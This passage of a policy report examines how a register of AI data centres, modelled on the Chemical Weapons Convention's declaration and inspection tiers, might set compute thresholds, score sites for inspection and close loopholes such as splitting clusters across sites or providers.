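These counts are minimums, because Epoch AI has since added more than 40 sites, some of which were probably running in June. By September the catalogue held a total of 13.9 million H100-equivalents. If sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents had the same average size and made up the same share of the total as in June, there would have been about 45 of them.

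No count exists for smaller sites, but the capacity outside the catalogue limits how many there can be. In September the catalogue covered 44% of world capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The world total was therefore about 31.7 million H100-equivalents, with 17.7 million outside the catalogue. That capacity could make up at most 177 clusters of 100,000 H100-equivalents or 1.1 million clusters of 16.

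The real numbers must be lower, since clusters vary in size and some delivered chips have not yet been installed. As a rough illustration, suppose the missing capacity is spread evenly across size bands from 16 to 100,000 chips, so that clusters of 100 to 1,000 chips hold as much in total as clusters of 1,000 to 10,000. No data supports this assumption, but it gives a more plausible picture than the upper limit.

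| Threshold (H100-equivalents) | Known sites, June 2026 | Most uncatalogued sites possible, September 2026 | Uncatalogued sites if evenly spread | Share of world capacity above the threshold if evenly spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 25 | 180 | 0 | 40% |
| 50,000 | 34 | 350 | 20 | 45% |
| 10,000 | 39 | 1,800 | 180 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 39 | 18,000 | 2,000 | 75% |
| 100 | 39 | 180,000 | 20,000 | 90% |
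| 16 | 39 | 1.1 million | 130,000 | 100% |

The upper limits depend heavily on how much the catalogue covers. At 30% coverage, the limit for sites of 100,000 would rise from about 180 to 325, and at 79% it would fall to 37. The limit for the smallest clusters, those of 16, is probably much too high. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they still do, and keep none of it in clusters that small, the limit falls to about 570,000.

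In the even-spread case, lowering the threshold from 100,000 to 1,000 H100-equivalents would add about 35% of the world's capacity and some 2,000 entries to the list. Lowering it further to 16 would add another 25% of capacity and well over 100,000 entries. A threshold of about 450 would produce a list as long as the Convention's register of other chemical production facilities (OCPFs). That threshold is close to the EU's reporting threshold of 500 kW, which could power about 525 H100-equivalents at September's efficiency.

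### How the number format changes the count

The American order's threshold could mean about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision or half as many at 8-bit, and the same two-to-one ratio applies to most AI chips. Of the 39 operating sites in the June data, 25 would have exceeded the threshold under the 16-bit reading and 34 under the 8-bit reading, so the choice of format alone would have decided whether the owners of nine sites had to report. If sparsity had counted too, all 39 would have exceeded it.

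Site counts can also overstate the number of clusters above a threshold. Epoch AI treats buildings within about 10 km of each other as one data centre if they share a hardware owner or operator, whether or not a network connects them. A site with 120,000 H100-equivalents split evenly between two unconnected clusters would count once in the table, though neither cluster would exceed 100,000.

The list is much shorter if it counts companies instead of sites. Nine known owners held 24 of the 25 largest sites in June, including seven held by Google, and the remaining site's owner was unknown. In 2024 the Commerce Department expected its rule to affect at most 15 companies. That estimate still looks reasonable for owners, though the number of sites has grown a great deal.

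### From chips to training runs

The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach two training thresholds, at 16-bit precision and 40% of the chips' peak speed.

| H100s | Time to perform 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to perform 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 50 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 290 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days |
| 1,475,000 | 5 hours | 2 days |

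The last row uses the size of Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest site at the end of November. The times would be half as long at 8-bit precision, which Epoch AI believes most leading developers now use for training.

A developer could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days with about 29,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, or half as many at 8-bit. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, would take about 2,900 at 16-bit. A register that started at 100,000 H100s would therefore leave out many sites that could train a model covered by European or Californian law. Lowering the register's threshold to 2,900 would add roughly 700 sites in the even-spread case.

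Developers might also divide a run among several sites, which would make any single-site threshold easier to avoid. Pilz and colleagues expect this to become more common if companies can't get enough power in one place.

### How fixed thresholds drift

The number of sites above a fixed threshold has grown quickly. The table uses the dated figures in Epoch AI's June catalogue, so the increase doesn't come from adding sites to the list. The earliest counts may be too low because the catalogue mostly leaves out older data centres.

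| Date | Sites with at least 50,000 H100-equivalents | Sites with at least 100,000 | Largest site |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 3 | 1 | 100,000 |
| June 2025 | 12 | 5 | 300,000 |
| December 2025 | 21 | 11 | 470,000 |
| June 2026 | 34 | 25 | 760,000 |

No site in this catalogue reached the American order's cluster threshold until almost a year after the order appeared in 2023. By the end of November 2026, the largest site was at about 15 times the threshold at 16-bit precision, and a rule meant for one or two exceptional machines covered ordinary large data centres.

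Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading systems grew 2.5 times a year from 2019 to early 2025. About half of the growth came from using more chips (1.6 times as many each year) and half from better ones (1.6 times as fast). At that rate the leading system would have reached about 10²¹ 16-bit operations per second by the end of November 2026, but Colossus 2 reached nearly 1.5 × 10²¹. Epoch AI likewise found that the record for a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, compared with every nine months in the earlier period.

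Forecasts for particular sites have been less reliable. In June, Epoch AI expected a data centre in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, to reach 990,000 H100-equivalents by mid-November and Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio to reach 1 million by October. At the end of November, Prometheus had 770,000, and the Cedar Rapids site wasn't among the five largest. Growth in the whole market has also slowed. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of newly sold chips grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

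By contrast, when a threshold is set in electrical power, a site below it can hold more computing power over time, because newer chips do more work per watt. The catalogued sites averaged about 730 H100-equivalents per megawatt in September 2024 and 1,050 two years later. A site just under the 50 MW threshold in the bills before Congress could therefore have held about 36,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 and 53,000 in 2026. Even so, the number of sites above 50 MW is still rising.

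The number of models above a fixed training threshold also grows over time. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) counted about 30 publicly available models above 10²⁵ FLOP in April 2025 and two above 10²⁶. They projected the world's AI computing power forward, then divided it among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017–2023. They forecast 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028 (90% confidence intervals).

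This forecast is hard to check because developers of closed models have disclosed little about their training since early 2025, but two of its assumptions look high compared with later data. Kumar and Manning expected computing power for AI to grow 4.1-fold a year, whereas Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock roughly tripled in 2025. Kumar and Manning also assumed that 40% of this computing power would go to training released models, a larger share than the leading developers' spending suggests.

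But hardware limits are unlikely to keep the number of models above the threshold low. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, the chips that OpenAI used at the end of 2025 could perform 10²⁶ FLOP more than 200 times in a year. The number depends mainly on how OpenAI and its competitors choose to use their chips.

A threshold set relative to the largest model would avoid most of this drift. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 14 to 16 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, with no clear rise through 2028. The same approach works less well for sites. In Epoch AI's June data, the number of sites with at least a tenth of the largest site's capacity doubled from 15 in June 2025 to 30 a year later, because many companies were building at a similar scale. That was still slower than the growth in the number of sites above 100,000, which rose fivefold over the same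 period.

The Convention's tonnage thresholds haven't had this problem. They have stayed the same since negotiators finished the treaty in 1992, and the number of inspectable OCPFs rose only about 8% between the inspection draw for 2018 and the end of 2024. Producing 200 tonnes of an organic chemical indicates about as much industrial capacity now as it did then, while 10²⁰ operations per second went from a world record to a common size in two years.

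### What the sites are used for

Most of the computing power on a register would not be used to train frontier models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI used at the end of 2025. The median estimates for these five leading developers add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the roughly 16 million then in operation. If companies had taken longer to install their chips and only 12 million were running, the share would be about half.

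Much of that 38% went to work other than final training runs. OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between research and inference (running finished models for users). In 2024, most of its research computing went to experiments rather than final training runs. If the other four developers divided theirs similarly, final training runs used less than a tenth of the world's AI computing power, or perhaps an eighth if only 12 million chips were running.

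The rest served cloud customers, smaller developers, image generators, robotics and the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements. Google has said that about half of its computing power for machine learning goes to its cloud business. Meta split its own such computing power about evenly between frontier AI and recommender systems in mid-2025, according to outside estimates.

Scientific computing makes up only a small share of the largest AI computing sites. Pilz and colleagues found that the public sector's share of AI supercomputing fell from about 60% in 2019 to less than 20% in 2025. In the June data, none of the 39 operating sites is listed as owned by a government laboratory or university. Summit, the US government machine that led in 2019, had the 16-bit speed of fewer than 4,000 H100s, so the threshold for registration would have to be well below 10,000 H100s to include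 many scientific systems.

The number of sites used for frontier training is much less certain than the share of computing power. The June data lists at least one of the five developers as an owner or user of 22 of the 25 sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents, five of the nine between 50,000 and 100,000, and one of the five smaller ones. A high threshold therefore mostly covers sites connected to frontier developers, and a lower one adds more sites whose users are unknown. The unknown users may include some of the same developers, since Epoch AI could name users for only 71 of the 96 sites in a later version of the catalogue.

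A site connected to a developer may not train models. If each of the 22 sites did only one kind of work, and the sites were divided among those kinds in the same proportions as OpenAI's computing power, at most five would be running final training at any time. In practice, one site can do several jobs and switch between them without any visible change to the building. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which xAI had built for its own models. The chips and address stayed the same, but a register listing the site's user would have been out of date.

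## Which features of the chemical tiers would work for a compute register?

The chemical tiers' separate thresholds for declaration and inspection would work best in a compute register. The catch-all tier and the relevance score would need changes. Counting last year's output and weighting inspections by geography would suit computing badly, and a compute register should settle its rule for selecting inspection sites earlier than the Convention did. Published authors have argued at length about whether computing power measures risk, but they have rarely compared chemical and compute registration feature by feature. The verdicts below, and any argument without a named author, are therefore inferences, mostly from the chemical record.

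### Does computing power measure risk well enough?

Heim and Koessler make the main case for compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). More training compute tends to reduce a model's errors, models with fewer errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to pose more risk. These correlations are imperfect, so Heim and Koessler call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They favour it anyway because officials can measure it cheaply, estimate it before training starts and check it without seeing the model. But they want it only as an initial filter. Officials would use compute to choose which models to examine, then use tests of those models' capabilities to decide which safety measures to require.

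The computer scientist Sara Hooker is more sceptical. In a passage that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes, she calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate how much training compute a developer could save without ending up with a weaker model:

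| Technique | Saving in training compute |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with the help of an existing one | Up to about 90% |
| Enlarging an existing model and training it further | 20–76% |
| Spending 100 to 1,000 times more computing on each answer | About 99% |

These estimates are rough because they come from experiments designed for other purposes. If the last one is right, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could match one trained with 10²⁶ and stay below both the European and the Californian thresholds. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that this trade has limits, since a model as old as GPT-4 might make little use of 100,000 times more computing. It also explains that legislators can't easily add inference to a training threshold because the total would depend on how people use the model as well as on the model itself.

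These techniques weaken limits on training runs more than they would weaken a register of sites. A site's capacity includes the chips used for inference as well as training, so a developer who moves computing from training to inference still needs a site for the hardware.

But a register has its own weaknesses. Many small sites can share the work of answering users. Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model with further training, typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. 1,000 H100s could fine-tune a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month. Better algorithms also reduce the hardware needed for a given capability.

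Rules for models already in use could cover part of the gap. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling inference and finds that 15 already have a basis in commercial technology. None is adequate against a technically capable state that runs the models itself, which is the case an international register would most need to cover.

Computing power is therefore good enough for deciding who has to register. It is a poor basis for deciding which registered sites are dangerous.

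### Separate thresholds for declaring and inspecting

Heim and Koessler argue that crude measures should trigger light duties and that stricter duties should have higher thresholds. They were writing about AI models, but the same reasoning supports the Convention's separate declaration and inspection thresholds for Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 sites. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that a duty to register above a compute threshold has little downside, except that some companies may do more paperwork than regulators intended. The chemical figures support this, since a declaration costs a firm far less than an inspection.

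Suppose owners had to declare sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, and inspectors could visit those with at least 100,000. The inspection threshold would be ten times the declaration threshold, as it is for Schedule 2 chemicals. Under the rough assumptions behind the site counts, the register would hold perhaps 200 to 300 sites, and inspectors could visit about 45 of them.

A practical reason to start the register at about 10,000 H100s is that rival governments could compare declarations of sites that large with satellite images. For smaller sites, they would mostly have to trust each other's lists. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software searched satellite images for data centres. The software found every one above 10 MW, enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s, and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or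 a supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container.

The main drawback is the gap between the two thresholds. A site with 90,000 H100s would be exempt from routine inspection but could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 32 days. How much this matters depends on the register's purpose. If governments only want to know where the computing power is, the gap does little harm. If they want to enforce a limit on training, they should derive the inspection threshold from that limit:

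Inspection threshold = training limit ÷ (useful speed per chip × longest acceptable time without a visit)

About 8,000 H100s, running at 16-bit precision and 40% of peak speed, would take a year to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. Under a limit of 10²⁶, that is the largest site inspectors could safely leave unvisited for a year. With 8-bit numbers, the largest would have about 4,000 H100s. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty sets a limit of 10²⁴, which lowers the 16-bit figure to 80 H100s and leaves very little room for sites that are declared but not inspected.

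The two thresholds are worth copying for a register that aims at transparency. A register that enforces a ban could use them only if the ban's limit were fairly high. In either case, inspectors would learn less about a data centre's purpose from a visit than they would about a chemical plant's. They can count the chips, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that they would still need to find out what the chips are doing.

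### A catch-all tier without Schedules

Nearly every large cluster would be the equivalent of an "other chemical production facility" (OCPF). Governments would list it for what it could do, because the same H100 can train a dangerous model, rank advertisements or forecast the weather, and no chip is the equivalent of sarin. OCPFs already make up most of the chemical register, but a compute register based on capacity alone would consist entirely of such sites.

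The Convention can tolerate a large bottom tier partly because the Schedules tell inspectors where to look first. A compute register would need a substitute, and there are four obvious candidates:

| Candidate | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip type | Inspectors can see and count chips | The same chip does harmless and dangerous work |
| Networking | Large training runs usually need fast links | Operators can change the links, and training over slow links is improving |
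| Declared workload | Describes what the site actually does | Operators can switch workloads without changing the building |
| Model capability | Closest of the four to the risk itself | Nobody knows it until after training, and a model can move between sites |

Chip type works best as a condition for entering the register. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that a list of all data centres above about 5 MW would consist mostly of sites without AI chips. It cites a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of data centres' electricity went to non-AI work, a share that has probably fallen since. There will still be disputes over which chips count, because no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges.

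Al Ramiah and colleagues consider networking and memory too complex and variable to be the main trigger for registration, though useful for secondary checks. Requiring facilities to declare their workload has a precedent in Schedule 2 declarations, which must state what a chemical is for, but a computing facility can change its workload much faster than a thiodiglycol plant can switch to a different business.

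Capability is the best substitute in principle. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that it is a better proxy for risk than training compute and easier to evaluate than risk itself. A register could therefore have an upper tier for sites that train or store models whose capabilities exceed an agreed level, and a catch-all tier for the rest. The draft treaty limits compute as a second choice to capability, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. The upper tier would have the same problem, since it would include a site only after the site had produced a model with worrying capabilities.

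A list of dangerous subjects would be even more like the Schedules. The lower US threshold for models trained on biological data is an example. Heim and Koessler doubt that this approach would work for specialised biological tools. These tools need about a hundredth of the compute that general-purpose models do, so a low threshold would apply to a great many developers, and there is little evidence that the tools become riskier with more compute.

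Size is a better guide to relevance in computing than in chemistry. The largest clusters are usually the most relevant, since most of the known ones have a link to a leading developer, whereas the largest chemical plants, which make methanol or urea, are among the least useful to a weapons programme. A catch-all tier based on size would therefore direct inspectors to roughly the right sites even without Schedules. The tier is worth copying if the threshold is high. A threshold as low as the Convention's 200 tonnes would leave inspectors with thousands of sites and little basis for choosing among them.

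### A relevance score for clusters

Size alone would rank a social network's advertising cluster above a smaller site where a laboratory adapts a dangerous model. A score in the form of the OPCW's A15 could correct this. The version here is a sketch, and its values are as arbitrary as A15's:

Score = C × L × W × P × A

| Factor | What it measures | Values |
|---|---|---|
| C | H100-equivalents in the site's largest cluster | 1 for 10,000 to 30,000; 3 for 30,000 to 100,000; 7 for 100,000 or more |
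| L | Links between servers | 1 if slow; 3 if fast enough for large training runs |
| W | Main workload over the year | 1 for recommender systems or science; 3 for running general-purpose models; 7 for training or undisclosed work |
| P | Whether the site trained or stored a model above the agreed capability level | 1 if not; 7 if so |
| A | Time since the last inspection | 1 if there was none in the past three years; otherwise the number of years since the last one, divided by 3 |

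Unlike M in the A15 formula, C keeps rising with size, but it has an upper limit, so it can't dominate the score as the number of plants can in A15. The period in A is three years instead of the ten in A15 because a data centre can change its chips and customers much faster than a chemical plant can change its reactors.

Consider three invented sites, all with fast links and no past inspections:

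| Site | Description | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 150,000 H100-equivalents, mainly training, with a model above the capability level | 7 × 3 × 7 × 7 × 1 | 1,029 |
| Birch | 120,000 H100-equivalents, recommending videos | 7 × 3 × 1 × 1 × 1 | 21 |
| Cedar | 20,000 H100-equivalents, fine-tuning a model above the capability level | 1 × 3 × 7 × 7 × 1 | 147 |

Cedar has a sixth of Birch's capacity and seven times its score. That is the main reason to want a score at all.

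The score would also be easy to manipulate. Alder's operator could rent out enough chips for inference that training was no longer the main workload, which would reduce the score from 1,029 to 441. If the operator also trained the next model elsewhere and moved the old one out before the reporting year began, the score would fall to 63. Splitting the network into two clusters of 75,000 chips would then lower it to 27, barely above Birch's. Alder would still have all 150,000 chips, and the operator could restore the links after filing the declaration.

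A pesticide factory can lower its A15 score by counting four plants as one, but it can't move its reactors elsewhere during reporting. A compute score would need stronger protection against temporary changes. The simplest method is to use each factor's highest value from the past three years, much as the Convention keeps a Schedule 2 plant on the register for three years after its output falls. Alder would then keep its score of 1,029 for up to three years, whatever the operator changed. New sites have no history, so they could receive the top workload value until their first inspection.

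The yes-or-no factor P is crude, and it depends on capability tests that are still unreliable. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a measure that could replace it for now, a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute. With equal weights, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that uses 100 times the usual compute per answer would rank equal to one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP that uses the usual amount. Regulators would need inference data that developers don't currently have to report.

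The idea of a score is therefore worth copying, but A15's factors are not. The score also has to influence the draw, because a better formula for clusters would achieve little if geography outweighed it, as it largely does with A15.

### Last year's output or installed capacity

For unlisted chemicals, the Convention counts only the previous year's production. A compute register could similarly count the operations a cluster performed in the previous year. That is a better measure of a site's activities than its chip count, and owners of idle hardware would have no reason to object because they would not have to register.

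The main problem with a threshold based on output is timing. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could start a training run on 1 January and finish 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of the month. Under the Convention's timetable for annual declarations, the run might not appear in the register for another 14 months. Output is also hard to check, because inspectors would need the operator's logs, which could reveal research plans. Chips are easier to count and are in place before the run begins.

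The Convention's own strictest rules, those for Schedule 1 chemicals, limit the capacity of reaction vessels. The draft treaty goes further and counts broken and surplus AI chips as working ones until officials certify their destruction. Without such a rule, an operator could declare 30,000 chips "out of service" and switch them back on after an inspection.

Capacity is a clear measure only if the rules specify how to count it. Under the 2023 US order, the choice of number format could double the capacity an owner had to report. For training runs, the draft treaty addresses this problem by counting either the 16-bit equivalent or the total operations in the format used, whichever is higher. A register could apply the same rule to chip speeds.

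Annual reports would also be too slow. Under the Convention's deadline, the latest declared figure could be 15 months old by the time the next one arrived. At the recent pace, the record for a single site would grow more than fourfold in that time. The quarterly reports in the Commerce Department's proposal and the draft treaty's 90-day updates are more realistic. A compute register should therefore use installed capacity to decide who must declare, and ask for last year's use in the declaration.

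### What counts as one site?

An operator who wants to avoid a threshold of 100,000 H100-equivalents can divide the hardware. Suppose it needs 120,000 and arranges them in one of three ways:

- Neighbouring buildings: three buildings on one campus hold 40,000 each, with fast links between them.
- Distant sites: three cities hold 40,000 each, with slow links, and all the chips work on one training run.
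- Rented capacity: a laboratory rents 40,000 from each of three cloud companies, which have no other chips at those sites, and uses them all for one run.

The table shows which arrangements would exceed the threshold under different rules for adding chips together.

| Rule: add chips that... | Neighbouring buildings | Distant sites | Rented capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are in one building | No | No | No |
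| Share a location and an operator, as at a plant site | Yes | No | No |
| Have fast links | Yes | No | No |
| Belong to one owner | Yes | Yes | No |
| Work on the same job | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Convention's definition of a plant site works well for the first arrangement, and its rule of adding up production of unlisted chemicals across the whole site is worth copying. The definition fails for the other two arrangements because computing facilities in different cities can share a single job over a cable, which chemical plants can't do.

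The draft treaty's broader definition covers all three, because it also combines chips that work on the same job. The draft also bars states from splitting clusters or rotating chips between sites to avoid monitoring, and it lets the treaty's technical body order a state to move its chips to fewer sites. But inspectors can apply the rule about shared jobs only if they know about the job. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that training spread over many small clusters makes inspections for hidden sites less useful. It says whistleblower programmes and records of who has held each chip should still work, because they don't depend on the size of the building. Koopmanschap and Barten say that as training over slow links improves, any given threshold becomes harder to maintain.

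The Convention's national totals, which include plants too small to declare, offer a partial solution. A compute register could require any company to report its total capacity once it passed 100,000 H100-equivalents, even if no single site did. A few companies own most of the world's AI computing power, so a handful of reports would cover most of it.

Rented capacity is the hardest case, because chip owners may not know that a customer also rents elsewhere. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* explains that proposals to make data centres verify customers' identities usually have compute thresholds too. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required checks only on customers who used enough computing to train a model covered by the bill. A laboratory that divided a training run among three providers could stay below the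 threshold at each.

The providers would therefore have to report large customers to the register, which could add up each customer's computing capacity across providers. Ansari considers such checks easier for training, where a few identifiable customers book long jobs, than for inference, where software often generates huge numbers of small requests. A reporting level of, say, 10,000 H100-equivalents per customer would exclude ordinary users, though a laboratory could still use shell companies to conceal its total.

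The best arrangement would keep the physical site as the unit for addresses and inspections, but apply the threshold to each owner's and customer's total across sites as well as to each site. A company then could not avoid registration by dividing its hardware among smaller sites.

### A weighted lottery when computing is concentrated

When sites are selected at random, operators can't be sure when inspectors will come, and governments can't accuse officials of choosing targets for political reasons. Both advantages would apply to computing facilities as well as chemical plants. But random selection is necessary only when there are too many sites to visit them all. An inspectorate that carried out 200 inspections a year, as the OPCW did in 2024, could visit each of about 45 sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents four times a year.

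At lower thresholds, a compute register would need a random draw to choose which sites to inspect, and the Convention's geographical formula would then produce strange results. In a hypothetical register of 400 sites, the United States has 300, China has 60, and 20 other countries have two each. The table applies the OPCW's formula to these sites as a single pool, with each site given a score of 100.

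| Location | Sites | Share of sites | Share of draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 300 | 75% | 25% |
| China | 60 | 15% | 12% |
| 20 other countries | 40 | 10% | 63% |

Almost two-thirds of the inspection draws would go to a tenth of the sites. The Convention's national ceiling would skew the distribution further by limiting the United States to 18 inspections a year. At that rate, visiting each American site once would take about 17 years, several times longer than most chips are likely to remain competitive.

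The square root makes more sense for chemicals, because declarable plants are spread over many more countries. For AI computing, most governments would mainly want to know about the few countries and companies that own most of it. Public data on ownership may understate some countries' importance. In the figures that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, China owns only 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips, but another 3.36 million belong to smaller or unknown owners.

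Small countries still need inspections. A developer might build in one because nobody expects an inspection there, and a company can own chips far from its headquarters. A guaranteed visit every few years to each country with a registered site would cover small countries more cheaply than the square-root rule does.

A compute register should therefore keep the random draw but drop the geographical formula. It could inspect all the largest sites every year and select the rest by score, with a minimum for each country and each major operator. The minimum for operators matters because one company can own many of the largest sites.

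The likely political objection is that the United States and China would receive most of the inspections, and neither would join easily without a limit on them. A ceiling that rises in proportion to a country's registered capacity would limit visits without making inspections rarer as the country builds more sites.

### Agreeing the rules before the register opens

The Convention left states to agree in its third year on part of the method for selecting sites to inspect, and they never did. By then each government could estimate how many inspections a given rule would bring to its own industry. Negotiators of a compute treaty would have the best chance of agreeing on a method before governments exchange declarations. The advantage would be smaller than it was for chemicals, because public catalogues already show where many of the largest data centres are, and American negotiators would know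 from the start that most rules would lead to inspections in the United States.

Insisting on a permanent selection rule first could delay the register for years, whereas the OPCW's interim method at least let inspections go ahead. The better precedent is the provision that started OCPF inspections automatically unless the Conference voted to stop them. A compute treaty could include a complete selection rule that applies from the first day until the parties agree on another. Governments that dislike the rule would then gain nothing by delay alone and would have to propose a better one.

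Thresholds need a similar arrangement because a fixed one will not last, but authors disagree about which way it should move. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP that should rise over time, so that it keeps applying to only a few frontier systems. Kumar and Manning warn that a fixed threshold could strain regulators as more models exceed it every year. Koopmanschap and Barten want thresholds to fall, because better algorithms let developers reach the same dangerous capability with less compute. Heim and Koessler expect changes in both directions, depending partly on how well society adapts to more capable models.

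The disagreement over whether to raise or lower the threshold is mostly about the register's purpose. A register meant to follow the most advanced developers can raise its threshold as they grow. One meant to keep a particular capability out of reach has to lower its threshold as that capability requires less compute, which soon becomes impractical. If the compute needed fell by two-thirds a year, a threshold of 100,000 H100-equivalents would have to drop to about 11,000 after two years and 3,700 after three. At that size, satellites can no longer reliably find undeclared sites.

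Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel review the limits regularly and use broad capability tests to calibrate them. When a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than earlier models needed, the panel would lower the threshold. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper from the AI developer Cohere, also suggests that policymakers consider thresholds that change over time, along with clearer rules for counting FLOP.

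Someone must also have the authority to act on a panel's advice. The European Commission can already change the AI Act's compute threshold without a new law. Under the draft treaty, emergency changes lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approves them. Each member of the council has a veto, so one government could cancel an urgent change by doing nothing.

For routine updates, the opposite default would work better. The panel's figure would take effect after a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, unless a two-thirds majority of the parties rejected it. States may refuse to give a panel that much power. A treaty could make this more acceptable by limiting changes to perhaps a factor of three a year in either direction, and by letting the panel change the declaration threshold on its own but not the inspection threshold. An unwelcome change would then require a country to file some extra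 forms, but inspectors would gain access to more of its sites only if its government had agreed.
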